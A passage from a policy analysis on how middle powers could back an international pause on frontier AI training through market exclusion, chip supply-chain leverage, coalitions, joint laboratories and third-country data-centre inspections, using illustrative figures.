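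Whether exclusion works depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from the coalition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coalition excludes every developer that keeps training beyond a limit, and that a developer that pauses loses 40% of its sales outside the coalition to rivals. If 25% of its revenue comes from the coalition, continuing costs it that 25%, while pausing costs it 40% of the other 75%, or 30% of its total revenue, so it continues. Pausing becomes the better choice only if the coalition supplies more than about 29% of its revenue.

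The larger difficulty is that a company could keep its best model in-house to build the next one, and so lose little by being shut out of Europe.

A country that excludes a model also hurts itself. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the EU called for cooperation (MLex, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit days later, von der Leyen said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides that Europeans could use the best models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". Developers will find it hard to believe that these governments would ban their models after spending the summer asking for them.

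Europe could make the threat more credible by relying less on the models or by being able to evaluate them itself. In July the Commission published an action plan to strengthen its evaluation capacity and arrange secure access to advanced systems. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes that work as part of the foundation for transatlantic talks and eventually a global coalition.

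### Supply-chain parts

The signatories include some of the countries that chip production depends on. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed both declarations. Germany, home of Carl Zeiss, signed in September, and Japan, which dominates the supply of light-sensitive chemicals used to print advanced chips, signed in November. Chip production also depends on Taiwan, which isn't a UN member, and South Korea, but they signed neither declaration.

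China already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so a Dutch halt on exporting them would first hurt the factories that make chips for American developers. Washington could quickly retaliate against ASML, because the light sources in those machines come from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

Cutting off new machines would also work slowly, because factories would keep using the ones they have. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would take effect sooner. Either way, the chips already in data centres would keep running, so these measures suit a long pause much better than an emergency. They would be most useful as a penalty, with the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever of them broke a pause would lose its supplies.

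### Coalitions

Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board brings together regulators from the major economies, including the United States and China, to agree on standards that each country then puts into its own law, but it can't force anyone to comply. A similar body for AI could be set up without a treaty, so it wouldn't need 67 votes in the US Senate, but a government that wanted to race could ignore it.

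In November 2025, two Paris Peace Forum officials co-signed a call for mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). They cited a paper in which Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several European institutions warn that countries without their own advanced models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependence and weakness.

A joint laboratory would give its members a place in negotiations over a pause, since they would have AI development of their own to stop. It would also add another competitor, which raises the risk of disaster in most race models, and give its members the same reasons to refuse a pause that the leaders have now. Bengio signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, so he presumably thinks a joint laboratory and a pause are compatible. They would be most compatible if the members agreed from the start to stop at the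 same limit as everyone else and to let outsiders check.

### Verification services

These states can probably help most by offering inspectors. The United States and China might trust a third country's inspectors more than each other's, and those inspectors could examine a data centre and report only whether it complied.

Norway and Britain have tried something like this before. From 2007 they worked together on how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear state had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They staged mock inspections and built a device that showed only whether an object passed a test. AI inspections pose a similar problem, since the host has to prove what its chips are doing without revealing its training methods.

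The Paris Call supports some of the groundwork, including comparable test methods and common definitions of incidents. Britain already has an institute that tests frontier models, and its November statement with Norway provides for the two to exchange practices. But Beijing might not regard two NATO members as neutral. It might more readily accept inspectors from Singapore, Kenya or South Africa, but those countries would need years to hire and train them.

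Under the acceptance rule from the country profiles, inspection could achieve more than market pressure. In the profiles' example, which uses illustrative numbers, the chance that a state's rival would cheat and win was 0.40, and the state refused a pause because its expected loss was 0.55 and its expected gain 0.50. If third-country inspectors cut that chance to 0.34, the loss would fall to 0.49 and the state would accept. Market pressure would work by reducing the benefit of better AI that the state gives up, which was 0.10, and would have to cut it by more than half for the state to accept.

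Inspectors can't enter a data centre without permission, and neither the United States nor China has offered to admit any. Other countries can meanwhile practise inspections on their own territory. If Norway or the United Arab Emirates let a mixed team check the large data centres they host, the United States and China could judge the method on evidence before either had to accept it at home.
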